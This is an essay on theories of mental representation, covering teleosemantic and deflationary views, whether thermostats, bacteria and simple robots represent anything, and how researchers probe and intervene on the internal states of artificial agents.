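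If the line gets gradually darker with distance from a lamp at one end, *r* correlates with brightness as well as position, so perhaps it represents brightness instead. Shea replies that the correlation with position explains how the vehicle reaches the charger without further assumptions, while the correlation with brightness explains this only if we add that brightness correlates with position. He calls a correlation that explains without such an addition "unmediated explanatory information", and in his view a part that carries it represents the thing it correlates with. Likewise, a structural correspondence becomes content when it directly explains how the system performs its task functions.

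As a rough test, Shea suggests asking which correlation would help the system most if it were stronger. A closer match between *r* and position would bring the vehicle to the charger more often, while a closer match with brightness would help less, because brightness is an imperfect guide to position.

Millikan's theory requires a separate consumer that uses the representation, which is hard to identify in a brain whose parts send signals in every direction. Shea's theory requires only a set of parts that together carry out a procedure for performing the task. Each part usually has to keep track of something different, which narrows down what any one of them could represent.

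Shea's theory rules out "small dark moving thing" as what the frog's state represents, because a correlation with small dark things explains the frog's survival only if we add that they were food. The theory leaves open whether the state represents "flying insect" or "flying nutritious object". Shea accepts this because nothing in such a simple system depends on the difference. The toy vehicle's *t* could likewise represent the location of a charger or just of a place worth reaching.

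On Shea's theory, a state can misrepresent without any malfunction. If missing a predator is far worse than running away for nothing, selection may produce an animal that raises many false alarms. Its alarm state is then often inaccurate even though the animal is working as it should. But the theory excludes one kind of useful error. Christopher Peacocke imagined a creature that takes predators 30 feet away to be only 20 feet away, and survives because it runs faster as a result. If the creature uses the state only to run away, the theory implies that the state means "30 feet" and is correct. It could be wrong only if some other use gave it a different content.

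Shea also allows deliberate design to provide task functions, so the artificial pancreas can misrepresent its wearer's blood sugar. Its engineers' intentions then determine what counts as an error, as with Dennett's drinks machine. Those intentions may matter less in a system that adjusts itself by feedback, as some trained neural networks do.

The theory also distinguishes a blob that simulates the slope from one that uses a stored table, though McGregor and Chrisley's scientist would have to treat them alike. The simulating blob may have a series of states that correspond to the ball's successive positions, and these may help explain how the blob finds the right chute. The blob with the table has no such states. To find out what either blob represents, the scientist would have to look inside it and learn something about its history.

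### Swampman

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and, by chance, producing an exact physical duplicate of him. This duplicate, Swampman, would walk and talk as Davidson did, so we could predict his behavior just as well by attributing beliefs and goals to him. But he has no history of selection. If content depends on functions that come from such a history, his inner states have no content.

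Millikan accepts this. She argues that what we know about people applies to them because they share an ancestry, so if it were true of Swampman, that would be an accident. Shea isn't convinced, because the laws of falling bodies would apply to Swampman and that would be no accident, so we need a reason why psychology should be different. Papineau argues that content has turned out to depend on history in the actual world, where there are no swamp creatures, so our concept doesn't have to cover them.

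Shea limits the problem by noting that his theory doesn't cover conscious states or human thoughts, so it leaves open whether Swampman has those from the start. For simpler states, he imagines two swamp monkeys. One reaches for any grape it sees, and the other always reaches 15 degrees to the right of it. He argues that neither gets anything right or wrong at first. But once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, which keep it alive and reinforce its reaching, it has task functions and states with content. On a theory that recognises only evolved functions, it would never have either.

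The monkeys seem to differ even in their first minute, when one is about to eat and the other isn't. We could capture this difference by defining functions in terms of a system's present organisation. John Bigelow and Robert Pargetter proposed in 1987 that a part's functions are the effects that make an organism more likely to succeed under natural selection. Paul Griffiths similarly defines functions by their contribution to reproduction rather than survival. He points to male marsupials that put so much effort into a single mating season that they are much more likely to die. On either view, the first monkey's reaching has a function immediately, whatever the monkey's past.

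Shea objects that whether an effect is useful depends on the circumstances. The second monkey would do very well if it saw the world through a prism that shifted everything 15 degrees to the left. We therefore have to specify which circumstances count and how many generations ahead to look. Appealing to history answers both questions, because the circumstances that count are those in which the behaviour became established. Shea also argues that a future benefit can't explain why an animal behaves as it does. This seems less decisive, since the animal already has the tendency to benefit, though that tendency doesn't explain how the animal came to have it.

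Both approaches have drawbacks. If functions depend on present organisation, an observer has to choose which circumstances are relevant, much as McGregor and Chrisley's scientist had to decide which trials were typical. If functions depend on history, two physically identical systems could differ in what their states mean, and no examination of the systems as they are now would reveal the difference.

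### Content as a gloss

Egan, in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation*, thinks science doesn't need what these theories are meant to provide. She accepts that there are vehicles, the physical states that do the representing. In an adding machine, for example, states that stand for 2 and 3 cause a state that stands for 5. But the machine moves from one state to the next because of their physical properties alone, and we assign the numbers when we interpret the states.

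On Egan's view, a computational theory of vision or movement has three parts: the mathematical function that the mechanism computes, the procedures and structures it uses, and the facts about which inner states normally accompany which outside conditions. Together these explain why the system usually succeeds and sometimes fails. When scientists add that a state represents an edge or a face, they are giving what Egan calls a gloss. The gloss connects the theory to the ability they set out to explain and helps them keep track of what the mechanism is doing. It can also be a placeholder for a theory that nobody has worked out yet.

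Egan would say that what the frog's state represents depends on our interests. Someone studying the frog's role in the pond ecosystem will probably say it represents a fly, and someone studying the frog's eyes may prefer to say it represents a small dark moving thing. She doesn't think either is mistaken.

Egan argues in a reply to Shea's book that Shea's theory, too, arrives at definite contents only with the help of pragmatic considerations. Shea answers that causal explanation is objective, and that if it weren't, every other science would have the same problem. The two might still disagree about the frog. Its cells' activity correlates with food only because it correlates with small dark things, so one could say that the correlation with food is indirect. Shea can reply that he is explaining how frogs came to be fed and survive, and that evolution made helping to feed the frog the cells'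 function, whatever our interests. That is a good reply if evolutionary history does single out one function.

In *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, Heemskerk (2025) tries to answer Egan while accepting her view that content helps explain behaviour only if it meets two conditions. First, scientists must distinguish inner states partly by their contents, so that a different content would mean a change in what the system does or how it does it. Second, something other than the scientists' convenience must determine those contents. Egan thinks neither condition is met. For example, if some cells respond equally to faces and to two dots above a curved line, a scientist might say they represent faces just because readers care about faces.

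Heemskerk argues that a 2017 study of face recognition by Chang and Tsao meets both conditions. In that study, what the cells represent depends on encoding and decoding, roughly how features of a face determine the cells' activity and how the system can recover those features from it. The system's own ability to tell features apart and use them limits what its states could represent, regardless of what the researchers find convenient to say.

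One good case is enough to show that content isn't always a gloss. Heemskerk claims no more than that, since he expects content to be a gloss in some other studies. But he establishes only that content meets conditions Egan regards as necessary, and she gives no sufficient ones. It is also unclear how far the approach extends. If what a system can distinguish determines what it represents, the frog's cells may represent small dark things, and responding to the pellet would not be a mistake.

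Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, suggests that we can understand how talk of representation helps neuroscience without deciding what representation is. Researchers describe part of the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek astronomical device, as representing the moon's uneven motion. This helps them see how its gears work, because they can use the moon's motion as a model of the gears' motion. Richmond thinks neuroscientists treat the brain in much the same way. He may be right about how the language helps, but someone who wants to know whether a robot has made a mistake still needs to know what determines the content of its inner states.

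### Four requirements

Egan's theory and Shea's have more in common than their conclusions suggest. Both include real inner structures, their correlations with the surroundings, and the way the system uses them. Egan denies that these facts are enough to give a state one definite content. For anyone who thinks they can be, the theories together suggest four requirements for an inner state to represent something:

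- **A vehicle.** There is a physical state or structure that we can pick out within the system and that affects what the system does.
- **An exploitable relation.** The vehicle correlates with some condition, or a group of vehicles mirrors a structure, for a reason that carries over to new cases.
- **A use.** The system relies on that relation to do something, so the vehicle does more than pass a cause along, as the philosopher William Ramsey also insists.
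- **A standard of error.** Something other than the vehicle's present cause, such as its function, determines when it is accurate.

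## Whether thermostats, bacteria and simple robots represent anything

Many thermostats contain a bimetallic strip, two thin layers of different metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other when heated, so the strip bends as the room warms and straightens as it cools. Once the strip is straight enough, it touches an electrical contact and turns on the heater.

The strip seems to meet all four requirements for representing something. Its curvature is a physical state that varies with the temperature for a stable reason. The thermostat uses it to control the heater, and the designers' purpose determines when it is wrong. For example, if sunlight warms the casing while the room stays cold, the strip bends as it would in a warm room and the heater stays off. Many philosophers would say that if the strip meets the requirements, they are too easy to meet.

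### The job-description challenge

Ramsey (2007), in *Demands on a representational theory*, complains that researchers increasingly use "representation" to mean little more than an inner state that has effects. He sets them the "job-description challenge" of explaining how a state functions as a representation in a physical system, and not merely as a link in a causal chain. Similarly, if a biologist says that an organ contains a pump but, when asked how it pumps, says only that it soaks up a certain chemical, she has described a sponge.

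An explanation of representation can fail by assuming too much or too little. If it includes an inner reader who consults the representation, we still have to explain how the reader understands it. If it requires only a state that responds to one thing and causes another, almost every moving part of every machine counts as a representation.

Ramsey uses a compass to separate this challenge from the question of where content comes from. The needle can indicate north because its direction depends on magnetic north. But the compass serves as a representation because a walker uses it to find out which way she is facing. Someone could fully understand the magnetism without knowing that anybody uses the needle this way.

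The strip bends away from the contact or back towards it, and nothing inside the thermostat interprets its movement. Ramsey elsewhere compares detectors of this kind to the firing pin of a gun. Pulling the trigger moves the pin, which sets off the cartridge. Few people would say that the pin represents the trigger, even though it was designed to do this and has malfunctioned if it slips forward by itself.

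Magnetotactic bacteria, which Fred Dretske introduced into this debate, each contain a chain of tiny magnets that lines up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so a bacterium that swims north along it also swims down, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that can harm it. If an experimenter reverses the field with a bar magnet, the bacteria swim up towards the oxygen. On a theory like Ruth Millikan's, the magnets' alignment represents the direction of oxygen-poor water, so the experimenter has caused a misrepresentation.

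By Ramsey's standard, the magnets inside a magnetotactic bacterium don't represent the direction of the magnetic field, because nothing in the cell uses them as a guide. They are fixed rigidly in place, so when the field turns them, it turns the whole bacterium. Even a dead bacterium lines up with the field, and a living one differs mainly in that it also swims.

### Whether the theories let in too much

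Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla object that saying the magnets represent something explains nothing. Biologists can already explain the bacterium's movement by its chemistry, its sensitivity to the field and the benefit of avoiding oxygen. Artiga (2016), in *Liberal Representationalism*, reconstructs their argument in three steps:

1. A state is a representation only if calling it one helps to explain something.
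2. We can explain what the bacterium does completely by correlations, functions and causes.
3. If we can do that, calling the state a representation explains nothing.

Artiga rejects the third step. According to the theories being criticized, to be a representation is just to have certain correlations and functions, so an explanation that uses these already uses representation. Similarly, we can explain how a fire went out by talking only about H₂O, but this doesn't show that water played no part in putting it out.

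This is a good answer to the argument as Artiga states it. But in *Challenging Liberal Representationalism*, Schulte (2019) distinguishes that argument from what he considers the real explanatory challenge. Ramsey, too, says he isn't objecting that a purely physical description is available. He accepts that representations must consist in something physical, and asks why these particular facts amount to representing when similar facts about a firing pin seem not to.

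Critics also point to bodily processes that fit the theories. Kim Sterelny mentions saliva, which glands produce when there is food and which prepares the digestive system for it. Schulte mentions vasopressin, a hormone that the brain releases when the blood becomes too concentrated and that makes the kidneys retain water. If a representation is any state that one part of a system has the function of producing in certain conditions and another part has the function of responding to, then saliva may represent food and vasopressin may represent concentrated blood.

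Artiga suggests that a theory could exclude saliva by requiring the link between a signal and its effect to be arbitrary. Many other brain states could have made a stickleback, a small fish, attack a red-bellied rival, but saliva is much more tightly connected to digestion. He also suggests looking at how a state helps. Food helps somebody directly, whereas a signal that there is food helps mainly because the food is there. He hopes this will exclude states such as blood oxygen level, which links the work of the muscles to that of the lungs. But he is willing to count the hormone vasopressin as a representation, since physiologists already describe hormones as signals between organs. The bimetallic strip would probably pass both tests, because engineers could have used a different device to switch the heater, and closing the contact is useful only if the room is cold.

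### Accepting very simple representations

Millikan accepts that simple detectors represent, but regards them as a limiting case, "in the way zero is a number". In *Strong Liberal Representationalism*, however, Artiga argues that many of them are as genuinely representational as beliefs. His claim concerns largely innate states that are triggered by a specific stimulus and have a specific effect.

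Artiga's main example is a cricket escaping from a bat. The bat's ultrasound activates receptors in the cricket's ears, the receptors activate a nerve cell called AN2, and AN2 makes the cricket steer away. Artiga argues that we can't understand how the cricket avoids bats unless we treat the receptors' activity as representing ultrasound and AN2's activity as representing a bat. He borrows this reasoning from Ramsey, who accepts that the intermediate states of an adding machine represent numbers because we otherwise couldn't understand how it adds. But we can describe a cricket turning away from ultrasound without treating any of its cells as representing something, whereas we can't explain what an adding machine is doing without referring to numbers.

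Artiga also says that attributing content leads to useful research. Scientists who asked which pattern of AN2's activity carries the message found that rapid bursts, but not isolated spikes, predict the cricket's turns. This is weaker evidence, because they could have asked which pattern causes the turn without supposing that either pattern means anything.

Artiga has a better argument, based on errors. Pheromone traps attract male moths by releasing the scent of a female. Artiga explains a moth's flight into the trap by saying that a state inside the moth represents a female that isn't there. An absent female can't cause the flight, so a list of the causes present would not include one. A critic can explain the flight by saying that the moth's response to the scent evolved because it usually led to females. Artiga replies that this is what it means for the state to represent a female, so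 the critic's explanation still relies on representation without using the word.

### Four conditions that would exclude some detectors

Other philosophers want to keep the general approach but add a condition. Four proposals are common:

- **Several states.** Some inner part has at least two states that indicate different things, and each state guides behaviour differently because of what it indicates.
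- **Constancy.** The system can respond to a property in its surroundings as the same while the stimulation of its senses changes, because its processing separates the effects of the property from those of the conditions.
- **Several cues.** The system can detect the same distant thing by different signs, so that if one were missing, another could produce the same inner state.
- **Use in absence.** The system can use the state to guide what it does while it is receiving no signals from whatever the state represents.

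We can apply these conditions to the strip, the bacterium's magnets, and three more cases. Argentine ants carry dead nestmates out of the nest when they detect certain chemicals. Plants have an internal clock that runs on a cycle of about a day. Rats have the inner map of linked place cells that lets them compare routes without moving.

| Condition | Bimetallic strip | Bacterium's magnets | Ant's corpse detector | Plant's clock | Rat's map |
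|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several states | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Constancy | No | No | No | Arguably | Yes |
| Several cues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use in absence | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The requirement of several states fits well with Dretske's later theory, in which a state gets its content by coming to control behaviour. The bacterium fails the requirement because its magnets have no separate inner states to connect to different movements. But the thermostat meets it, since its strip can be straight or bent, and engineers connected each state to the heater because of the temperature that goes with it. If the requirement was meant to exclude trivial cases, admitting a thermostat but not a living cell is a strange result.

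Burge proposes constancy as a mark of where perception begins. White paper in the shade may reflect less light into your eyes than grey paper in the sun, yet it looks white because your visual system corrects for the difference in lighting. A thermostat's metal strip makes no such correction, so it can't distinguish a warm room from sunlight on the casing.

However, a digital camera can correct for yellow lamplight so that paper comes out white, and nobody thinks the camera has a mind. In *Mindedness*, Aguilera Dreyse (2013) argues more generally that the criteria Fodor, Dretske and Burge propose all apply to artefacts that we have no good reason to credit with minds. Plants are also a problem for Burge. Their clocks keep time in warm and cool weather and on bright and dull days, so they seem to track the time of day despite large changes in the signals they receive. Burge could reply that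 only perceptual constancies count, but then he needs another way to say what makes a process perceptual.

Sterelny requires several cues as evidence that a state concerns a distant thing and not just the stimulus. Piping plovers take account of a predator's distance, direction of approach and apparent threat when they try to draw it away from their nests. If the predator had looked different or come from another direction, the birds would still have reacted, so the best explanation of their behaviour mentions the predator. The ants, by contrast, depend on the chemicals. When researchers put extracts of dead ants on live pupae, workers carried 90% of the pupae to the refuse pile.

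Artiga answers that the ants' behaviour evolved because it removes corpses, and that other species do this using other chemicals or touch. The dead nestmate is common to the different ways the ants might have evolved. He admits that these possibilities are more remote than a predator coming from another direction. But he argues that if we ignore them, we must also deny that infants have an innate representation of spiders, supposing that a fixed set of shapes triggers it. Sterelny could accept that the youngest infants have no such representation, so the example is less decisive than Artiga suggests.

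The condition is also easy to meet. An engineer could make a thermostat meet it by giving it two different kinds of thermometer, either of which could put the controller into the state that switches on the heater. Many magnetotactic bacteria also sense oxygen directly, but this doesn't help them meet the condition, because the magnetic field turns the cell's body and the oxygen changes how it swims, so no single inner state results from both.

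### Using a state when its object is absent

Andy Clark and Rick Grush base their version of the last condition on the control of movement. Signals from a moving arm may reach the brain too late to correct the movement. Clark and Grush suggest that the brain therefore uses an emulator, an inner circuit that receives a copy of each command and predicts what the arm will do. The prediction can guide the next command before the real signal arrives. The same circuit can also run while the arm is still, as when someone imagines reaching. The strip has nothing similar, because its shape always depends on its present temperature.

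Brinck and Gärdenfors (1999), in *Representation and Self-Awareness in Intentional Agents*, set a lower standard for representation and a higher one for planning. They say an animal moving automatically in response to light represents nothing, because its receptors just connect the signal to a movement. Representation begins when the animal adds information to the signal. A chicken that sees a certain shape in the sky as a hawk has a "cued" representation, which stands for something in its current situation. A "detached" representation doesn't need a prompt from the senses. A chimpanzee that leaves a termite hill to find a twig and make it into a stick for catching termites has a detached representation, because the stick doesn't exist yet.

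On their account, the chicken can represent a hawk without meeting the condition of use in absence. The condition matters more for what an animal can do. An animal with only cued representations has to solve problems by trial and error, but one with detached representations can try out actions in its head and avoid the dangerous ones.

Artiga thinks some philosophers confuse use in absence with the possibility of error. A moth's state is false if it occurs when no female is nearby, but the moth may still be unable to use that state to plan tomorrow's search. He sees no reason why representation should require this further ability.

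Even if it does, things without minds also meet the condition. The leaves of one Mediterranean mallow follow the sun during the day and turn overnight to face where it will rise. A programmable thermostat can store how fast a house warms up and turn the heating on at five so that the house is warm by six. Both use a record of past conditions to prepare for something that hasn't happened yet.

Lee and Calder (2023), in *The many problems with S-representation (and how to solve them)*, combine use in absence with other requirements for a representation that works like a map. Its structure must correspond to that of something in the surroundings, and the system must use the correspondence to guide its actions, be able to do so offline, and be able to detect and correct errors. The rat's map meets these conditions, since the rat can revise it when a route turns out to be wrong. Artiga objects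 that detecting an error requires a representation of one's own representations. This requirement seems too strong, since a thermostat could adjust its stored warming rate whenever the house was late to warm up.

Lee and Calder claim only that their conditions are sufficient, so a state that fails them might still represent something. The boundary between maps and detectors is also not entirely clear. According to Artiga, the philosopher Alex Morgan has argued that a cell which is active when something is present and inactive when it is absent is a very simple map. The bimetallic strip is a slightly better map, because its possible curvatures are in the same order as the temperatures. However, an on-off thermostat uses only one point in that order, so it leaves almost all of the correspondence between curvature and temperature unused.

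### The Watt governor

Some philosophers and engineers doubt that we need representations to explain simple intelligent behaviour. In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), Tim van Gelder argues for this view using the Watt governor, which regulates a steam engine's speed. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms. As the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine.

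An engineer might have designed a governor that measured the speed, compared it with a target, calculated a correction and then adjusted the valve. Each stage would pass a number to the next, and the numbers would represent speeds and valve settings. Watt's governor has no such stages. Van Gelder describes the arms by an equation:

d²*θ*/d*t*² = (*nω*)² cos *θ* sin *θ* − (*g*/*l*) sin *θ* − *r* d*θ*/d*t*

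Here *θ* is the arms' angle from the vertical, *ω* is the engine's speed, *n* depends on the gears, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is friction. If the speed stays constant, the arms settle where cos *θ* = *g*/(*l*(*nω*)²). With arms 25 cm long, the angle is about 56 degrees when the spindle turns 80 times a minute and about 69 degrees when it turns 100 times.

Van Gelder denies that the angle represents speed, although this makes it look as if it does. The formula holds only when the arms have settled. While the engine is speeding up, the arms lag behind, so the same angle can occur at different speeds. The angle and the speed also change each other at the same time, and he thinks the equation describes this relationship better than the idea of representation does.

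William Bechtel (1998), in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, replies that the arm angle does represent the speed. Watt needed the valve to respond to the engine's speed, and he included the arms because their angle could stand in for it. A representation can be slightly out of date, so the lag doesn't count against this. If the engine's speed keeps swinging above and below the target, we can say that the valve is responding to a speed the engine no longer has.

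Bechtel seems to be right that the angle of the arms carries information about speed and that the governor depends on it. His explanation also covers what the arms are for, which the equation leaves out. But the arms push the valve through a linkage, as a firing pin strikes a cartridge, so he hasn't met Ramsey's challenge. Anthony Chemero (2000), in *Anti-Representationalism and the Dynamical Stance*, accepts that the governor can count as having representations, but thinks that saying so adds little to our understanding of how it works once we have the equation.

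### Vehicles and robots

In *Vehicles* (1984), Valentino Braitenberg imagines a cart with two light sensors at the front and a motor for each back wheel. If each sensor drives the wheel on its own side, a light on the left speeds up the left wheel and the cart turns right, away from the light. If each sensor drives the opposite wheel, the cart turns towards the light and speeds up as it gets closer. Braitenberg calls the first cart a coward and the second aggressive, although they differ only in their wiring.

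The carts show that an observer will attribute fears and aims to a very simple machine. They are less useful as evidence against representation. In both carts, the current from the left sensor varies with the light on the left and affects the steering, so the carts have a vehicle of content, a correlation and a use. They lack a standard of error, but on a functional theory the purpose of the person who wires the cart can supply one, even though nobody could discover that purpose by inspecting the wires. If she crosses the wires so that the cart will find a lamp above its charger, the current can misrepresent where the charger is, whereas nothing the cart does is a mistake if she crosses them out of curiosity.

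Rodney Brooks built real robots on similar principles. He connected sensing to action in separate layers, such as one for avoiding obstacles and another for wandering, and used no central model of the world. One robot from his laboratory, Herbert, collected drinks cans. Its arm began to reach when the arm's controller detected that the wheels had stopped, without any message from the part that had driven Herbert up to the can. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers, so it would also close on a can that somebody placed there.

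Herbert is good evidence that a robot can do a fairly complicated task without a central map or plan. But its arm used the stopped wheels as a sign that a can was within reach, and a jammed wheel would have made that sign misleading. Artiga would probably count this as a simple representation. Brooks's group also built Toto, a robot that stored landmarks as linked points and used the links to return to places it had visited. Toto's map was spread across many small processes, but it guided the robot to places that its sensors couldn't detect.

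Lee and Calder allow that a bacterium might manage without representations even if reasoning about what might have happened requires them. If so, the success of a robot like Herbert is only weak evidence about whether tasks that depend on absent things require representations.

### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin (2012), in *Radicalizing Enactivism*, argue that basic cognition has no content, even in animals far more complicated than a bacterium. They take content to involve conditions under which something is true or accurate. The number of rings in a tree varies with its age, but the rings are not a claim about its age that could be false. If information is only this kind of correlation, an animal can use information without using content. Hutto and Myin call the task of explaining how content arises from information the "hard problem of content".

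Philosophers usually explain representation by appealing to functions, because functions make error possible. Hutto and Myin accept that evolution can direct an animal's responses at particular things, such as food or predators, but deny that this gives the responses truth conditions. A heart that stops has failed to do what it evolved to do, but it hasn't misrepresented anything. Hutto and Myin think content appears only with language and shared practices in which people hold one another to standards of truth.

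Hutto and Myin's argument exposes a gap in theories that rely on correlation alone, but it is less convincing against a theory like Millikan's. A heart's pumping helps the body whatever is happening elsewhere, whereas the state that makes a moth fly towards a scent helps the moth only if the scent leads to a female. We can therefore specify a condition in the world that the moth's success depends on. Hutto and Myin can still say that this is a condition for success and not for truth. To answer them, we would need to settle whether a state's truth is anything more than the condition its use depends on.

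Dretske defined what a state indicates as the smallest range of conditions *i* for which P(*i* | *v*) = 1, where *v* is the activation of the state. If a cell responds to cows and sometimes to horses, it indicates only "cow or horse", and learning has to narrow what it represents to cows. Rupert (2018), in *Representation and mental representation*, thinks that people expect too much from a scientific theory if they require "indicates" to have the same meaning as in ordinary speech. In his view, a scientist may define the word as Dretske does and see whether the resulting theory explains behaviour.

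Rupert also doesn't have to decide whether every detector represents something. He proposes that a detector becomes a mental representation when it belongs to a system that behaves intelligently, its effects on behaviour concern the things it detects, and it plays this role because of distinctively cognitive processes such as learning from errors. The detector in an ordinary thermostat doesn't qualify because the thermostat doesn't behave intelligently or learn. This result is sensible, but much of the difficulty remains in deciding what counts as "intelligent" and "cognitive".

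### Which disagreements are about words

No measurement of a thermostat's bimetallic strip would settle whether it represents the temperature. Ramsey and Artiga could agree about how the strip bends, what it switches and why engineers put it there, and still disagree about whether to call it a representation. The same is true of the bacterium's magnets, and of Watt's governor once everyone accepts the equation describing it and his reason for adding the arms.

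Ramsey denies that his dispute is merely verbal. He imagines a scientist who calls her theory of disease representational but uses "representations" to mean viruses and bacteria. Her theory may be true, but it isn't about representation, and the word will mislead people. Someone who hears that a thermostat represents the temperature may likewise expect it to remember yesterday's temperature or notice when its reading is wrong. The simplest remedy is to say which of these things the thermostat can do.

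Whether a system has those abilities is an empirical question. Researchers can test whether an ant responds to a corpse without the usual chemicals, whether a plant's leaves still turn after a night without the usual signals, and whether a robot can reach a place that its sensors can't detect. Lee and Calder similarly separate conceptual objections, about whether a certain kind of state would count as a representation, from empirical ones, about whether our best theories of cognition need such states. Evidence about rats can answer an empirical objection, but not the conceptual objection that even a perfect inner map would represent nothing.

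Hutto and Myin's objection is conceptual, but not merely verbal. They and Millikan can agree on every fact about how the moth evolved and how its nerves work, yet disagree about whether those facts are enough for one of the moth's states to be false, or only for its flight to fail.

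## Experiments that look for representations inside artificial agents

Researchers can record every internal state of an artificial agent, change any of those states and run the same trial again, which nobody can do with a moth or a rat. This lets them test whether a state guides the agent's behaviour or only accompanies it, though it doesn't determine what the word "representation" should mean.

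### An agent that catches circles

Beer (2003), in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*, analysed a simulated agent that moves left and right while objects fall one at a time from above. Its task is to catch circles and avoid diamonds. Seven distance sensors feed five inner neurons, which drive two motor neurons. The inner neurons also affect one another, so their activity depends on earlier inputs as well as the current one.

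Beer used an evolutionary algorithm to set the strengths of the connections. It varied them at random and favoured the versions that scored best. After 80 generations the best agent scored 99.83% on the 24 trials the algorithm used for selection, and 97.08% on 10,000 trials with random starting positions. The agent first moves underneath an object, then passes back and forth below it. If the object is a circle, these movements shrink until the agent is centred, but if it is a diamond, the agent eventually moves far to one side.

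Beer found no neuron that detects corners and none that registers the decision to catch. The inner neurons were active at several points in both kinds of trial. The agent's behaviour depends on an object's width, but he found no combination of neurons whose activity stood for the width. He explains the behaviour with equations that describe how the agent's state and input at each moment determine how the state changes next. The two shapes gradually push the state onto different paths.

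This approach can also explain mistakes. The agent always wrongly catches a diamond that starts exactly above its centre, because its body, its network and the object are all symmetrical, so nothing makes it move left rather than right. This explanation doesn't require the agent to have mistaken the diamond for a circle.

Beer points out that an agent needs only internal states, not representations, to respond differently to the same input at different times, and that every physical system has internal states. But he concedes that his task may be too easy to test whether an agent needs representations. The falling object is always in view, so nothing inside the agent has to stand in for it.

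Mirolli (2012), in *Representations in Dynamical Embodied Agents*, followed up on this weakness. He counted an internal state as a representation if it stood in for something, and looked for such states in agents that sorted objects into categories. He found none in the first task, but agents with no internal states also did well, so the task was a poor test. He then made a simple change so that the task depended more on representation, and found internal states that met his standard. Beer's result therefore shows that an agent can sort objects without representing them, but we can't assume the same of agents with harder tasks.

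### Information beyond the senses

Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, proposed a way to measure how much an agent represents. Let *E* be the state of its surroundings, *S* the current state of its sensors and *M* its other internal states. The amount of representation is the information that *M* carries about *E* beyond what *S* already carries:

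*R* = *H*(*E* : *M* | *S*) = *H*(*E* | *S*) − *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*)

*H*(*E* | *S*) is the uncertainty, in bits, about the surroundings that remains once we know the sensor readings. *H*(*E* | *S*, *M*) is the uncertainty that remains once we also know the internal states.

Suppose a falling block is equally likely to be moving left or right, and one node in the agent's network may track its direction.

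| Situation | Uncertainty given the sensors | Uncertainty given the sensors and the node | *R* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors don't show the direction, node always matches it | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Sensors don't show the direction, node matches it 90% of the time | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| Sensors don't show the direction, node only copies the sensors | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Sensors show the direction, node always matches it | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits |

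Marstaller and his co-authors exclude the information in the sensors from their measure because otherwise a digital camera would count as representing every scene it photographed. The curvature of a thermostat's metal strip scores zero because the strip is itself the sensor. But the measure excludes little else. A camera that kept its previous picture could have a positive score, because that picture may show something that has since moved out of view.

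They tested the measure on agents that had to catch small blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and the agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so most readings fitted blocks of either size. An agent could succeed only by comparing readings from at least two moments. They evolved each of two kinds of network 200 times, for 10,000 generations each time. Both kinds had ten inner nodes. One used artificial neurons that add up weighted inputs, and the other, called Markov brains, used logical rules such as "and" and "or".

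In 18 of the 200 runs, the Markov brains evolved to handle all 80 starting conditions correctly. The best neural network handled 77. Average *R* rose with performance in both kinds of network. At the end of the runs, Markov brains with a higher *R* tended to perform better (a correlation of 0.55). The neural networks showed no such relationship (−0.10, which could easily be chance), so a high *R* is not always a sign of a capable agent.

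To calculate *R*, Marstaller and colleagues had to decide which facts about the world to include. They chose four: whether any sensor was active, which side the block was on, how large it was and which way it was moving. They admit that this choice reflects their own view of what matters.

The measure also doesn't show what a node's state means. A node that matches the block's direction 90% of the time and one that matches it 10% of the time have the same *R*, because both are equally informative. The formula also leaves out the agent's actions, so it counts information that the agent never uses. The researchers describe a separate test for idle nodes, in which they hold a node permanently on or off and see whether performance changes. If it does, the node affects performance, but perhaps not because of the information they measured.

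### Decoding a state and changing it

Researchers usually look for information in larger networks by decoding. They record a network's activity at thousands of moments, along with a fact about each moment, such as a box's position. They then train a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the fact from the activity, and test it on new recordings. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries information about the box's position.

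A powerful probe might compute the box's position from raw information that the network merely passes along. To check for this, researchers can apply the same probe to the raw input or to an untrained network. But even if the probe does much better on the trained network, the network may not use the information. For example, a robot's camera might feed two circuits, one that steers the robot and one that connects to nothing else. A probe could read the box's position from the second circuit, but cutting that circuit would not change what the robot did.

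To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers have to intervene by changing the activity and observing what happens. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of how AI models misjudge hazards on construction sites, uses both methods for this reason.

An intervention needs controls as well. Beer warns that if disturbing part of an agent causes misbehaviour, this shows only that the part plays some role in the dynamics. The evidence for representation is stronger if changing an internal state produces the behaviour we would expect from its supposed content. For example, if a state means that the box is on the left, changing it to the state for "right" should make the robot reach to the right, and a random change of the same size should not.

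These methods bear on different requirements for representation.

| Method | What it can show |
|---|---|
| Decoding a fact from a state | There is a candidate vehicle, with a correlation that holds in new cases |
| Disabling the state | The system depends on the state |
| Changing the state and getting the predicted behaviour | The system uses the state as the proposed content implies |
| Tracing how selection, training or design shaped the state | There is a standard of error |

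### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents to navigate replicas of real houses. Each agent knew the coordinates of its goal and could sense its own movement, but it couldn't see or feel walls. The researchers rewarded progress towards the goal and gave the agent's network a general-purpose memory with no map-like structure. In houses it had never visited, the trained agent reached its goal 95.1% of the time. Its routes had an efficiency score of 62.9%, where 100% means always taking the shortest route. A simple wall-following program scored 46%, even when the researchers told it which way to turn at each wall.

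The agent depended on its memory. When the researchers let it use only its current observation, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they let it use more of its past, up to about 1,000 steps, in which it travelled 89 metres on average. This shows that the agent used information from much earlier, but it doesn't show that the information formed a map.

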